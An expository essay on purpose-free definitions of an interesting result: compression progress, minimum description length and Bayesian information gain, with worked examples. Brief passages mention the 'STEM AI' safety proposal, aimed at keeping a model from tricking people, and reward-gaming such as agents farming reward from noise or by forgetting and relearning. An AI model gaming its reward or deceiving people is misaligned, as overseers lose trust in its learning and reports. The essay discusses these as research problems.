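# Compression progress and information gain as purpose-free definitions of an interesting result

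## What it would mean to define an interesting result without a user

An interesting result here is a finding worth keeping, such as a theorem, a law or a regularity in data that stands out from the many other true statements around it. Most accounts of what makes a finding worth keeping refer to the people who wanted it, the decisions it improves or the experts who admire it. Researchers, mostly in computer science, have proposed several purpose-free definitions, which mention no user, goal or decision. Some measure how much a result shortens the description of data, some measure how much it changes an observer's beliefs, and others try to separate the structured part of data from the random part.

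The problem behind these proposals is that true statements are easy to produce. A machine can start from a few axioms, apply every rule of inference in every order, and list true statements forever. Early researchers in automated reasoning called this the British Museum algorithm. Gangloff (2026) remarks in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that it "yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics". On Gangloff's account, mathematics records a small framework of concepts and results from which a reader could rebuild the rest, and a theorem is interesting if it belongs in that framework.

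Hard results are becoming cheap too. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. People had already done much of the selecting, because OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 known open problems. A system that writes its own conjectures has no such list. Gangloff observes that research agents already produce ideas, conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, so the bottleneck moves from generating results to selecting them.

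The obvious way to select interesting results is to ask what people would think of them. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its collection of unsolved problems. *About FrontierMath* classes a problem as a "major advance" if the median person in a broad area such as number theory would take note of a solution, and as a "breakthrough" if the median mathematician would want to know about it even if they work outside the area. This definition is usable provided someone can predict how mathematicians will react.

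One reason to define an interesting result without a user comes from AI safety. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "STEM AI", a model that learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while its developers inspect its internals to check that it models nothing else. A model with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be much less able to trick people. (The overview cites Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's essay "Thoughts on Human Models" for the fuller case.) Such a system could not guess which theorems a mathematician would enjoy, so if it had to choose its own problems, it would need a criterion that it could compute from the science alone. People could sort its output instead, but their reading time would again limit how much could be used. Even under this proposal, a model that considers only science might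 still build other models that consider more, and a system that cannot think about people cannot help to align AI with them.

People also disagree about interest. In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues asked 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad which factors make a problem interesting, and for every factor answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on importance, novelty and four other dimensions, and their scores correlated at 0.57 on average. Agreement on novelty alone can be much worse. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports expert novelty ratings of 98 research ideas on a ten-point scale. Two experts gave the same score in 19.6% of pairs and came within one point in 49.1%.

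Interest could still be measurable despite this disagreement. Novelty is not the same as interest, and averaging ratings removes much of the scatter. When Mishra and colleagues split a group of crowdworkers into halves, one half's average ratings of contest problems accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other half's. The disagreement is a good argument against relying on one rater, but less so against relying on a panel.

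A panel may still be the wrong judge of work that nobody requested. After OpenAI's release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, answered in *The Mathocalypse* by imagining the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan about his strange new identities. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the new results, but expects uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas in them. If he is right, accepting only requested results would mean discarding results that have no users yet but will later.

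Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that a result that teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing, because the two learn differently and know different things. Human taste, or a language model's imitation of it, may therefore be a poor guide in areas where people have not yet developed intuitions. The drawback of this view is that a finding can score highly for a program but mean nothing to anyone.

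### What an observer knows and what it wants

A purpose-free definition can still depend on an observer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat interest as a relation between an object's structure and the current state of whoever or whatever is learning from it. That state includes what the learner knows, but it need not include goals.

A hiker and a miner both think there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and then both hear a perfectly reliable forecast. The hiker can use it to decide whether to carry a coat, but the miner will be underground all day and has nothing to decide. The value of information is how much better a particular decision-maker expects to do after learning something, so it is positive for the hiker and zero for the miner. A measure of belief change gives both the same score, because the forecast changes their beliefs by the same amount. It gives a score of zero for a second hiker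 who has the same plans as the first but already heard the forecast an hour ago.

We can test whether a measure is purpose-free by changing the observer's goals while holding its knowledge fixed. If the score changes, the measure is not purpose-free. Changing the observer's knowledge may also change the score, and usually should, because otherwise a theorem in every textbook would score as highly today as on the day it was discovered. One drawback is that somebody has to choose the observer, which raises the question of what guided the choice.

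### Bits, beliefs and programs

The measures use a few concepts, mostly from the information theory Claude Shannon published in 1948. The basic unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely items takes three such questions, or three bits.

Code length is the number of binary digits that a message takes up. Suppose a weather station records sun on half of all days, cloud on a quarter, and rain and snow on an eighth each. Two digits per day are enough to label four kinds of weather. A better code writes 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split the string without any separators. The average length is now

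½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 digits per day.

The code assigns −log₂ p digits to each outcome of probability p. This length is the outcome's surprisal, and the average surprisal, −Σ p log₂ p, is the entropy of the source. If the days are independent, no code that can be decoded unambiguously has a shorter average length. The saving of a quarter of a digit per day, about 91 digits a year, comes entirely from knowing how often each kind of weather occurs. An observer with better probabilities can write shorter records, and much of the subject rests on this link between prediction and compression.

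Probabilities also describe beliefs, which change with evidence. Suppose an observer thinks that a coin is either fair or two-headed, with probability ½ for each. These probabilities, held before seeing any evidence, are its prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After one toss that lands heads, the observer gives probability ⅔ to the two-headed coin and ⅓ to the fair one. If the toss lands tails instead, the observer is certain that the coin is fair.

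KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the size of such a change. With P for the beliefs before and Q for the beliefs after, and a sum over the hypotheses h, it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) log₂ (Q(h) / P(h)).

For heads this comes to ⅔ log₂ (4/3) + ⅓ log₂ (2/3), or about 0.08 bits. For tails it is exactly 1 bit. The divergence is called the information gain when it measures the change from an observer's beliefs before a result to its beliefs after it. Since the observer expects heads three times out of four, its expected gain from one toss is about 0.31 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping P and Q makes the figure for tails infinite, because Q then gives zero probability to a hypothesis that has nonzero probability under P.

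The formula also gives the average number of extra digits an observer needs when using a code designed for P on data that follow Q. At the weather station, the plain two-digit code would be ideal if all four kinds of weather were equally common. The divergence from that assumption to the true frequencies is a quarter of a digit per day, which is the amount the better code saves.

Surprisal and information gain are easy to confuse. The coin shows how far apart they can be:

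| The observer's belief before the toss | The toss | Surprisal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or two-headed, at even odds | Heads | 0.42 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Fair or two-headed, at even odds | Tails | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Certainly fair | Heads or tails | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Someone who knows that the coin is fair goes on being surprised, one bit per toss, and never learns anything.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't use probabilities. For a string x of binary digits, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A one-line program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than one that contains them in full. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 digits, while there are 2ⁿ strings of n digits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a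 program that saves more than ten digits. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. That amount is negligible for long strings but can outweigh the differences in K between short ones.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for a string whose K exceeds a billion bits, and print it. The string would then have a short program, which is a contradiction. In practice, researchers use an ordinary compressor. The length of its output plus the length of the decompressor gives an upper limit on K, but this limit can be very loose. A zip utility essentially cannot compress the binary digits of pi, though a short program can print any number of them.

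### Four questions for every measure

None of these quantities is yet a definition of an interesting result. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are both highest for random data, so ranking results by either would put static at the top. The first test of a definition is therefore whether it gives pure noise a score of zero. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe the standard failure, the "noisy TV", in which an agent rewarded for every failed prediction watches a screen of static indefinitely because it can never learn to predict the next frame. Surprisal fails this test. Information gain passes it in the last row of the table, where the observer already knows that the source is random, but the case is harder when the observer does not know this.

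Information gain can score a trivial fact above an important one. Counting the leaves on a tree yields about 20 bits if the number could be any of about a million equally likely values, while learning whether a new drug works yields only one bit if the odds start even. In mathematics, Gangloff compares Euclid's theorem that the primes never run out, which has a proof of only a few lines, with routine calculations that are quick to state and laborious to prove, so the ratio of proof length to statement length can rank the calculations above the theorem. A measure of novelty can make the opposite error and score a useful result too low, because a reformulation that adds no new fact may still shorten many proofs.

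Someone can raise a compression-based score by manufacturing data. If they copy one sentence a million times, the file will compress to a tiny fraction of its size. The regularity is real, but the only thing to discover is the repetition they put there. This matters most in automated research, where one program may both choose the data and be scored on it.

The remaining question is whether people value the results that score highly. This uses people's judgments to check the definition without making them part of it. Similarly, the physical definition of temperature does not mention how anything feels to the touch, but nobody would have accepted a scale that put ice above steam. According to Gangloff, most current systems select their output with a single proxy, such as compression or the verdict of a language model, and nobody had compared those proxies with the results that mathematicians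 single out. A mismatch would not by itself show whether the measure or people's judgment was wrong. On Herrmann and Schmidhuber's view, a machine may have the most to learn from some of the results that people pass over. Distinguishing those results from errors in the measure takes other evidence, such as whether the neglected results later prove useful.

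## Value as compression: description length and compression progress

Familiar things are easy to compress, so a short description cannot by itself make a result interesting. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) instead defines data as interesting to an observer for as long as the observer is learning to describe them in fewer bits, and he measures the interest by the number of bits saved.

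The observer first stores its history h, which is everything it has seen and done. (Schmidhuber thinks this is realistic: he estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second.) The observer also has a compressor, a program that reproduces the history, and C(compressor, h) is the number of bits in the resulting description. A learning algorithm works on the stored history and produces a new compressor. The observer then measures the new compressor on the same history and subtracts:

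compression progress = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h).

Both measurements must use the same history. If an observer turns from a screen of static to a blank wall, its incoming data then take almost no bits to record, but the observer has learned nothing. The formula gives zero because the compressor has not changed.

Schmidhuber's examples of boring data are a dark room and a screen of white noise. An observer that stays in the dark room soon predicts its input perfectly and can't compress it any further. White noise takes many bits to encode, and studying it doesn't reduce that number. Progress is possible only if the data contain a regularity that the observer does not yet know and that its learning algorithm can find. Schmidhuber's first systems, in 1990, earned a reward whenever their predictions failed. In 1991 he began to reward improvements in prediction instead, to avoid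 the noisy-TV problem, in which a system keeps earning rewards by watching noise it can't predict.

Schmidhuber sees the history of physics as a series of savings in description length. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that greatly shortens records of falling apples and other objects. General relativity saves more bits because it compactly explains many observations that deviate from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving.

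He gives no bit count for either theory, and any count would depend on the observer's history. An observer that has only timed falling apples with a stopwatch would lose bits by switching from Newton's law to general relativity, because the equations take longer to write down and the corrections are far too small to show up in its timings. The switch saves bits once the history includes precise observations of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's law does not quite fit.

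The score is purpose-free because it depends only on the observer's history, compressor and learning algorithm, not on what the observer wants. Schmidhuber separates it from external rewards, such as the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day. He does refer to goals when he justifies the score, arguing that an observer that explains its past better can usually predict and plan better. He acknowledges that this justification ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm.

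Researchers still study compression progress as a reward for learning machines. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) try to make precise what they call the "folk claim" that the reward is credible because an agent earns it only by learning. Defining progress as the old description length minus the new one already gives some protection against unearned reward. On a fixed history, successive savings add up to the first description length minus the last, so an agent that forgets a law and relearns it gains nothing overall. If only improvements counted, the agent could collect the same saving repeatedly by forgetting and relearning the law.

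### A record of 1,000 answers

Suppose an observer has recorded the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 900 of them are yes. If it knows nothing about the answers, it writes one digit for each, or 1,000 bits in all. If it knows that 90% are yes, it can use the code that suits those odds, in which a yes takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits and a no takes −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits. (A code can use fractions of a bit on average by encoding many answers together.) The record now takes

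900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32 ≈ 469 bits.

Decoding these bits requires knowing the bias, so the description has to state that too. The number of yeses could be anything from 0 to 1,000, and stating it exactly would take about 10 bits. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the shortest total description of n outcomes states the bias only to a precision of about 1/√n. For 1,000 answers, this means choosing among roughly 32 values, which takes 5 bits instead of 10. The rounding makes the rest of the record at most about two bits longer. Grünwald and Roos (2019) give the general result in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*: a well-behaved model with k adjustable numbers adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits, plus an amount that does not grow with n.

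The full description therefore takes about 474 bits, and learning the bias saves about 526.

An observer that never states the bias needs almost the same number of bits. Grünwald and Roos describe a rule for predicting each answer from the earlier ones. After m answers, of which y were yes, the observer assigns a probability of (y + ½)/(m + 1) to the next answer being yes. This probability starts at ½ and eventually settles near 90%. Encoded with these predictions, the whole record takes about 474.3 bits. The poor early predictions add about 5 bits, roughly as many as stating the bias would have added.

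A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses yields no compression progress, even though it will probably not contain exactly 500 heads. If it contains 516, a code built for 51.6% heads would shorten the record by about 0.7 bits, but stating the new figure would add about 5 bits. The plain code of one bit per toss is still the shortest description.

The biased record also stops being interesting once the observer knows the bias. The remaining 469 bits encode which questions got a no, and if those are random, further study cannot shorten them. A second record from the same source would yield almost no compression progress, because the observer's compressor already accounts for the bias.

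The saving also depends on how much data the regularity covers. Learning the bias saves about 3 bits when nine of ten answers are yes, and about 531,000 bits when a million answers have the same proportion. The observer learns essentially the same fact each time, though more data makes the estimate more precise and better supported. A high score may therefore mean that a law is deep, or only that the observer kept many records of one thing.

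Schmidhuber's basic measure counts only the length of the program that reproduces the history, so a faster method that is no shorter scores nothing. He also gives a version that adds the logarithm of the running time, which makes halving the time worth one bit. Suppose a program spends nearly all its time splitting a signal of a million points into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, one of the most widely used algorithms in engineering, cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 50,000. The second version scores this at about 16 bits, compared with 526 for the bias in the yes-or-no record. Neither version comes close to reflecting the algorithm's importance.

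### Paying for the model

The 474-bit description is a two-part code. It first states a model (90% yes) and then states the data given that model. Jorma Rissanen turned this into a general method of statistics in 1978, under the name minimum description length, or MDL. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related method ten years earlier. In its simplest form, MDL selects the hypothesis H that minimises

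L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number that describe the data D with its help.

Grünwald's physical example is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the time each fall took. To compress the table, an observer states the coefficients of a second-degree polynomial, the heights, and then the small differences between the measured and predicted times. A straight line would take fewer bits to state but leave larger differences. A polynomial of high enough degree would pass through every point but need as many coefficients as there are points. The total description length is smallest somewhere in between.

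Compression can measure interest only if the first term, the model's length, is counted. Without it, an observer could adopt a "model" that contains the whole record, and the data would take no further bits. Every record, even one of static, would then yield a complete saving. Counting the model's length ensures that memorising a record saves nothing.

The two-part code also separates structure from accident. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so it is all structure and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin and is all accident. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones, and that proportion is its structure. A code that uses the proportion shortens the sequence to about 7,200 bits, nearly all of which record the accidental order of the digits.

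MDL compares hypotheses at one moment, while compression progress measures how far the shortest total description length falls between two moments. Both therefore have the difficulty that someone must choose a code for hypotheses. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another. This choice can decide the result when there is little data. It hardly matters when there is enough, because for a wide range of models any fixed code that includes the right hypothesis eventually leads to it.

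Rissanen later removed much of this freedom by assigning one code to a whole family of hypotheses. The complexity penalty then depends on how many distinguishable hypotheses the family contains, not on how they are written. Grünwald illustrates this with two formulas that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Stevens's formula, y = axᵇ, and Fechner's, y = a ln(x + b), each have two adjustable numbers. In 2000, Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated samples of four points from Fechner's formula with some noise. Stevens's formula still fitted the points better in 67% of trials, because it can fit more patterns. The newer form of MDL gives Stevens's formula a larger penalty, so it selects Fechner's when both fit equally well.

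This method needs families that meet certain mathematical conditions, and someone still has to decide which families to compare. In the record of 1,000 answers, reasonable codes differ by only a few bits out of 526. But a new theory that covers only a few observations might save bits under one reasonable code and lose them under another, so the measure is least reliable when scientists first have to judge a theory.

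Rissanen did not assume that any of the models is true. He held that noise is whatever a given model leaves unexplained and that a better model may always turn up. Coin tosses therefore score zero only relative to the models the observer can try. A pseudorandom string would also score zero if the observer could not tell it from noise, even though a short program produced it. A false theory can still save many bits, as Newton's does.

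### Interest as expected progress

An observer finds out how many bits a result saves only after it has done the learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that this is too late for a machine that writes its own problems, because it has to choose among them before it uses the computing time. In May 2026 they redefined interest as the compression progress that an observer can expect from further effort. They also presented the argument as a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They think the new definition is closer to everyday speech, in which people call a thing interesting when they feel there is more to discover in it.

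Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask how much an observer can infer from the course of its past progress alone. The obvious alternative is to train a second model to predict the progress of the first, but they give three reasons why this is hard. An object stops being interesting once the first model has absorbed it, so the correct prediction keeps changing. Each training example requires measuring how much the first model learns from an object, which may take a full round of training. And when a model improves after seeing many objects together, it is hard to tell which of them helped.

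They write B for the compressed history and o for a new object, and study the combined string x = Bo. If o is random relative to B, it only adds bits. If o has a pattern unrelated to B, the observer can compress o, but the pattern doesn't help compress B. The most interesting objects share structure with the history, so that o shortens the description of B, or B shortens the description of o. An example is a law that explains both old and new observations.

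The complexity-runtime profile shows how the description of x shrinks as the observer computes for longer. For each number of steps r, the curve gives the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. When r is small, the only such program is one that contains x in full. For a million binary digits of pi, the curve therefore starts at about a million bits, then drops to the length of a short program once r is large enough to calculate the digits. Each drop is a discovery, and the question is whether the part of the curve already seen can predict another drop.

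To answer it, Herrmann and Schmidhuber count how many strings have each shape of curve. They use a related curve based on two-part codes, in which the model is a set of strings and the data part picks out one member. For the record of 1,000 answers, the set of all strings of 1,000 digits takes almost no bits to describe (given the length), but picking out one member takes 1,000 bits. The set of strings with exactly 100 noes takes about 10 bits to describe and has about 2⁴⁶⁴ members, so the total is about 474 bits. If the order of the answers is random, each further bit added to the model can only halve the set, which removes one bit from the data part and leaves the total unchanged.

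Let m be the number of model bits at the latest drop and k the total description length reached there. For the record of answers, m is 10 and k is 474. Let t be the number of model bits up to which the observer has searched. The difference t − m is the stagnation length, which says how far the observer has searched since its last success. (The value of m at the very last drop is the string's sophistication.)

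The central result follows from a counting theorem by Nikolay Vereshchagin and Alexander Shen. About 2^(k − m) strings share a curve whose last drop is at m with total k, because the remaining k − m bits are random and can take any values. If there are no more drops, there are thus about 2^(k − m) candidates for x. If another drop is still to come, it needs a model of at least t bits, which leaves fewer bits free to vary. Adding up all the possible later drops gives about 2^(k − t + 1) candidates. When every string of the same length is equally likely, the chance of another drop is the second number as a share of the total, or roughly

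2^−(t − m).

Each extra bit of stagnation halves both the chance of another discovery and the expected progress. Most of the remaining chance lies just beyond the point the observer has reached.

The formula is accurate only up to a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length. For a string of 1,000 digits, that factor could easily be 1,000, which would offset ten bits of stagnation. The result therefore gives the rate at which the chance of further progress falls, but not a usable probability.

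In this theory, how recently the last drop occurred matters far more than the number and size of earlier drops. Some existing learning systems choose the task on which they have recently improved most, and the result suggests that they should also take into account how recently the improvement came. The same rule would steer an observer away from a problem on which there has been no progress for decades. Yet mathematicians often value a solution more because the problem went unsolved for so long, so an old problem can score low on expected progress even when many people want its solution. Herrmann and Schmidhuber do not rule out such late breakthroughs, since for every possible shape of curve there are strings that follow it closely, but strings with a long pause before a large drop are rare under the probabilities they assume.

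### Three assumptions about the world

Those probabilities are priors over all the strings an observer might meet. Under the Length prior, a string's probability depends only on its length, as if its characters were typed at random. Under the Algorithmic prior, a program is typed at random and the string is whatever the program prints, so strings with short programs are more likely. The Speed prior also gives less weight to long-running programs.

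| Prior | Chance of another drop | Expected final description length if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Falls as 2^−(t − m) | k − 2 |
| Algorithmic | Falls at the same rate, but is about k − t − 1 times higher | (k + t)/2 |
| Speed | Close to zero | (k + t − 1)/2 |

Suppose that the observer could save at most k − t = 100 more bits. Under the Length prior, another drop would save about two bits on average, though this figure is not literal because the counting theorem is not accurate to two bits. Under the Algorithmic prior, another drop is about 99 times as likely and would save about 50 bits, so expected progress is about 2,475 times as large. This is because highly compressible strings are rare, but each is more probable under the Algorithmic prior because it has a short program. The two effects cancel, so a large final saving is about as likely as a small one.

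Under the Speed prior, there is almost no prospect of progress. The theory converts model bits into running time with the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any computable function, so adding even one bit to the model brings an enormous penalty under the Speed prior. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the near-zero figure is partly an artefact of these impossible running times.

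They therefore also tested the idea with running times that are practical on real computers. They ran every program up to a certain length, for at most 100,000 steps each, in three simple systems. Each system is universal in its unrestricted form, meaning it can carry out any computation.

- A 2-tag system repeatedly deletes the first two letters of a word and adds letters at the end. The researchers ran about 120 million sets of rules, always starting from the word "aaa".
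- Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells, each according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They used a ring of 512 cells and about 34 million starting patterns.
- Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions. They left out the one that reads input and ran all of the roughly 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 instructions.

Many outputs each came from several programs with different lengths and running times. For each of these outputs, Herrmann and Schmidhuber traced how the length of the shortest known program fell as the step limit rose, then weighted the outputs by each prior. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. Expected progress was highest under the Algorithmic prior. Under the Speed prior, it was higher than the theory predicts, especially for Rule 110, where patterns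 take a long time to develop and no program runs very quickly.

The experiments show that progress is predictable in small computable systems as well as in the idealised theory. The scale is tiny, because a Rule 110 program of at most 25 digits can shrink by at most 25 bits. Short programs also produced the outputs, which were weighted by the same priors the theory assumes, so they are weak evidence of which prior fits real scientific data.

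The experiments did not test whether predictable progress matters to anyone. Nobody rated the outputs, and no output was a law, a theorem or an observation of anything outside the computer. Looks (2010), crediting Rayhawk, had raised the same doubt about Schmidhuber's original definition, pointing out that some things that count as interesting under it do not interest people.

### Natural data, content and human taste

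In *Position*, a January version of the argument, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) stress that predictions of progress depend heavily on the kinds of objects an observer meets. They doubt that any of the three priors describes nature well. Under those priors only the most recent drop matters, whereas people expect a long, steady run of discoveries to continue. Weather, climate, living things and some mathematical objects, such as the Mandelbrot set, seem to yield new regularities at every scale. For such objects a long record of past progress should be better evidence of more to come, but nobody has yet worked out which prior would produce them.

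Herrmann and Schmidhuber warn that objects a machine generates for itself can give some progress at first and then leave nothing more to learn. A filter that selects objects by their past savings would keep choosing these shallow ones. This is one reason they switched from past to expected progress, although predictions based on recent savings could also favor shallow objects for a while.

An obvious objection is that an observer should consider what an object is, not only the shape of a curve. Before making any progress on a problem, a physicist may see that it resembles others that turned out to be rich. Herrmann and Schmidhuber answer that such knowledge acts as a more specific prior. An observer that recognises a noisy recording should expect progress to stop early, while one that recognises a mathematical proof can expect many steady drops. The reply is reasonable, but it makes much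 of the definition depend on the prior. An experienced observer forms its prior from the problems it has studied, and something had to guide its choice of those problems.

The main practical alternative is to ask a language model. In OMNI, a framework Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model judges which new tasks a learning agent should try. The reasoning is that the model has learned from its training text what people consider new and worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice and helps to avoid dull or repetitive tasks, but they object to it as a long-term criterion for a machine that improves itself.

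They argue in part that people and machines learn differently, which also makes borrowed human taste a weak guide in unexplored fields. They add that a language model has no special access to its own "compression frontier", where more effort would shorten its descriptions most. It rates data by an outside standard and does not detect what it is about to learn.

These arguments are strongest for a machine deciding what to study next. They do not show that compression progress would be a better guide for people deciding which of the machine's results to read. Those readers have different histories and compressors, so a result that saves the machine thousands of bits may save them none. If the formula is to score results for people, its observer would have to be a person or a good model of one, and a language model trained on human writing is one of the few candidates available.

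## Value as reduced uncertainty: information gain and Bayesian surprise

Information gain scores a result by how much it changes an observer's beliefs, so it needs probabilities but, unlike compression progress, no compressor. The idea goes back to 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to compare experiments for someone who wants, in the words of *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, "simply to gain knowledge about a phenomenon".

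Let θ be the unknown quantity and y the outcome of an experiment. The observer starts with a prior p(θ) and a model p(y | θ), which gives the probability of each outcome for each value of θ. Bayes' rule then gives p(θ | y), the beliefs the observer would hold after seeing y. Lindley's measure is the KL divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones, averaged over the possible outcomes:

expected gain = Σ p(y) D(p(θ | y) ‖ p(θ)).

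Writing out the divergence turns this into a sum, over both θ and y, of p(y) p(θ | y) log₂ (p(θ | y) / p(θ)). The product p(y) p(θ | y) is the joint probability p(θ, y), so

expected gain = Σ p(θ, y) log₂ (p(θ, y) / (p(θ) p(y))).

This is the mutual information between θ and y. It is zero if the two are independent and positive otherwise, so on average no experiment has a negative value. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey of the field, also writes it as a difference between two entropies:

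expected gain = H(y) − H(y | θ).

H(y) is the observer's average surprisal at the outcome, and H(y | θ) is the average surprisal that would remain if it already knew θ. Subtracting the second from the first removes the surprisal due to noise. If an observer considers every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 equally likely, its surprisal at the first toss is 1 bit. Someone who knew the bias would still face 0.72 bits on average, so the toss provides 0.28 bits about the bias. For a coin already known to be fair, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

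Nothing in the formula refers to a decision, although José Bernardo later derived it from one, the choice of which probabilities to report.

### The gain from a single result

Lindley's average is used to rank experiments before anyone runs them. Scoring an observed result requires the gain from that one outcome, and two natural definitions are the drop in the observer's entropy and the KL divergence. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) compares them. The two have the same average but can differ for a particular outcome.

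Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that a drug does not work, and a trial then leaves the odds even. The researcher's entropy has risen by 0.71 bits, so the information gain measured as a drop in entropy is negative. The KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old is 1.20 bits. The divergence is better suited to defining an interesting result, because a finding that overturns a confident belief should not count as a loss. It also stays the same if the researcher restates the unknown in other terms, such as odds instead of probabilities.

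Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, call this divergence surprise and use it to predict where people look in videos. They also propose a unit, the "wow", for a doubling of the probability of a model, which equals one bit because they take logarithms to base 2. The name Bayesian surprise dates from 2005, but Schmidhuber points out that a learning system used the same quantity as a reward in 1995.

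Bayesian surprise differs from outlier detection. If an observation has a probability of one in a million under each of two rival hypotheses, its surprisal is about 20 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because it gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

The coin of unknown bias shows how the gain behaves as evidence accumulates. After n heads in a row, the observer's belief in a bias θ is proportional to θⁿ, and the divergence from the uniform prior is

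log₂(n + 1) − (n / (n + 1)) log₂ e.

For ten heads this is 3.46 − 1.31, or about 2.15 bits.

| The observer's belief | What it sees | Surprisal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bias equally likely | One head | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Every bias equally likely | Ten heads | 3.46 bits | 2.15 bits |
| As revised after ten heads | Another head | 0.13 bits | 0.005 bits |
| As revised after ten heads | A tail | 3.58 bits | 0.55 bits |

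The score depends on how the results are divided. If the observer updates after each toss, the ten gains add up to only 0.55 bits, compared with 2.15 bits for a single update on all ten heads. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that expected gains add up correctly across a series of experiments. The gains from actual results need not. This is awkward for a definition of a good result, because a scientist could change the score by publishing one paper instead of ten.

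An observer that does not know it is watching noise gains a little information while it finds out. For an observer with the uniform prior, 1,000 tosses of a fair coin that give 500 heads produce about 1,005 bits of surprisal and 3.9 bits of gain. The gain comes from learning that the coin is close to fair. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes this contrast between surprisal and gain as the "snow-screen paradox". Static that suddenly appears on a television is very surprising at first, but Itti and Baldi observe that random pixels soon stop producing Bayesian surprise.

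### When the observer's model is wrong

This protection against noise depends on the observer having a hypothesis that describes the noise correctly. Suppose a coin is fair, but the observer considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and starts with even odds between them. A head moves the observer to 90% confidence in the first possibility, for a gain of 0.53 bits. A tail then brings it back to even odds, for a gain of 0.74 bits. The observer has gained 1.27 bits in total with no net change in its beliefs.

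The gains can continue forever as the observer's confidence moves back and forth between the two hypotheses. Over 1,000 tosses, they add up to about 39 bits on average. If one of the hypotheses were true, the expected total could not exceed 1 bit, because the observer started with only 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding the fair coin as a third hypothesis would solve the problem, but the observer cannot tell from its model that a hypothesis is missing.

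An observer with a wrong model can also choose the wrong experiments. Rainforth and colleagues warn of "serious pathologies", because Bayesian methods measure uncertainty within a model but not doubt about the model itself. Their extreme example is fitting a straight line, where the expected gain is always largest at the ends of the range. Suppose a farmer assumes that yield rises or falls in a straight line with the amount of fertiliser. To maximise expected gain, the farmer would test only no fertiliser and the maximum dose. If a moderate dose doubles the yield but the maximum dose gives the same yield as none, the farmer will become increasingly certain that fertiliser does nothing.

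In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to limit the damage from errors in the observer's model. Such errors affect the expected gain twice, through the outcomes the observer predicts and through the conclusions it would draw from them. They treat the choice of experiment as a game against an adversary that may replace the observer's model with any other within a fixed average KL divergence of it. The best defence is a cautious version of Bayes' rule that raises p(y | θ) to a power α between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary rule, and as α approaches 0, the guaranteed gain from every experiment falls to zero.

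With α = ½, the first head moves the two-hypothesis observer to odds of 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so the observer gains 0.19 bits instead of 0.53. Its confidence still wanders because neither hypothesis is true, but it moves in smaller steps. Using α = ½ therefore reduces the reward for noise here but doesn't remove it, and the observer has to choose α before it sees how wrong its model is.

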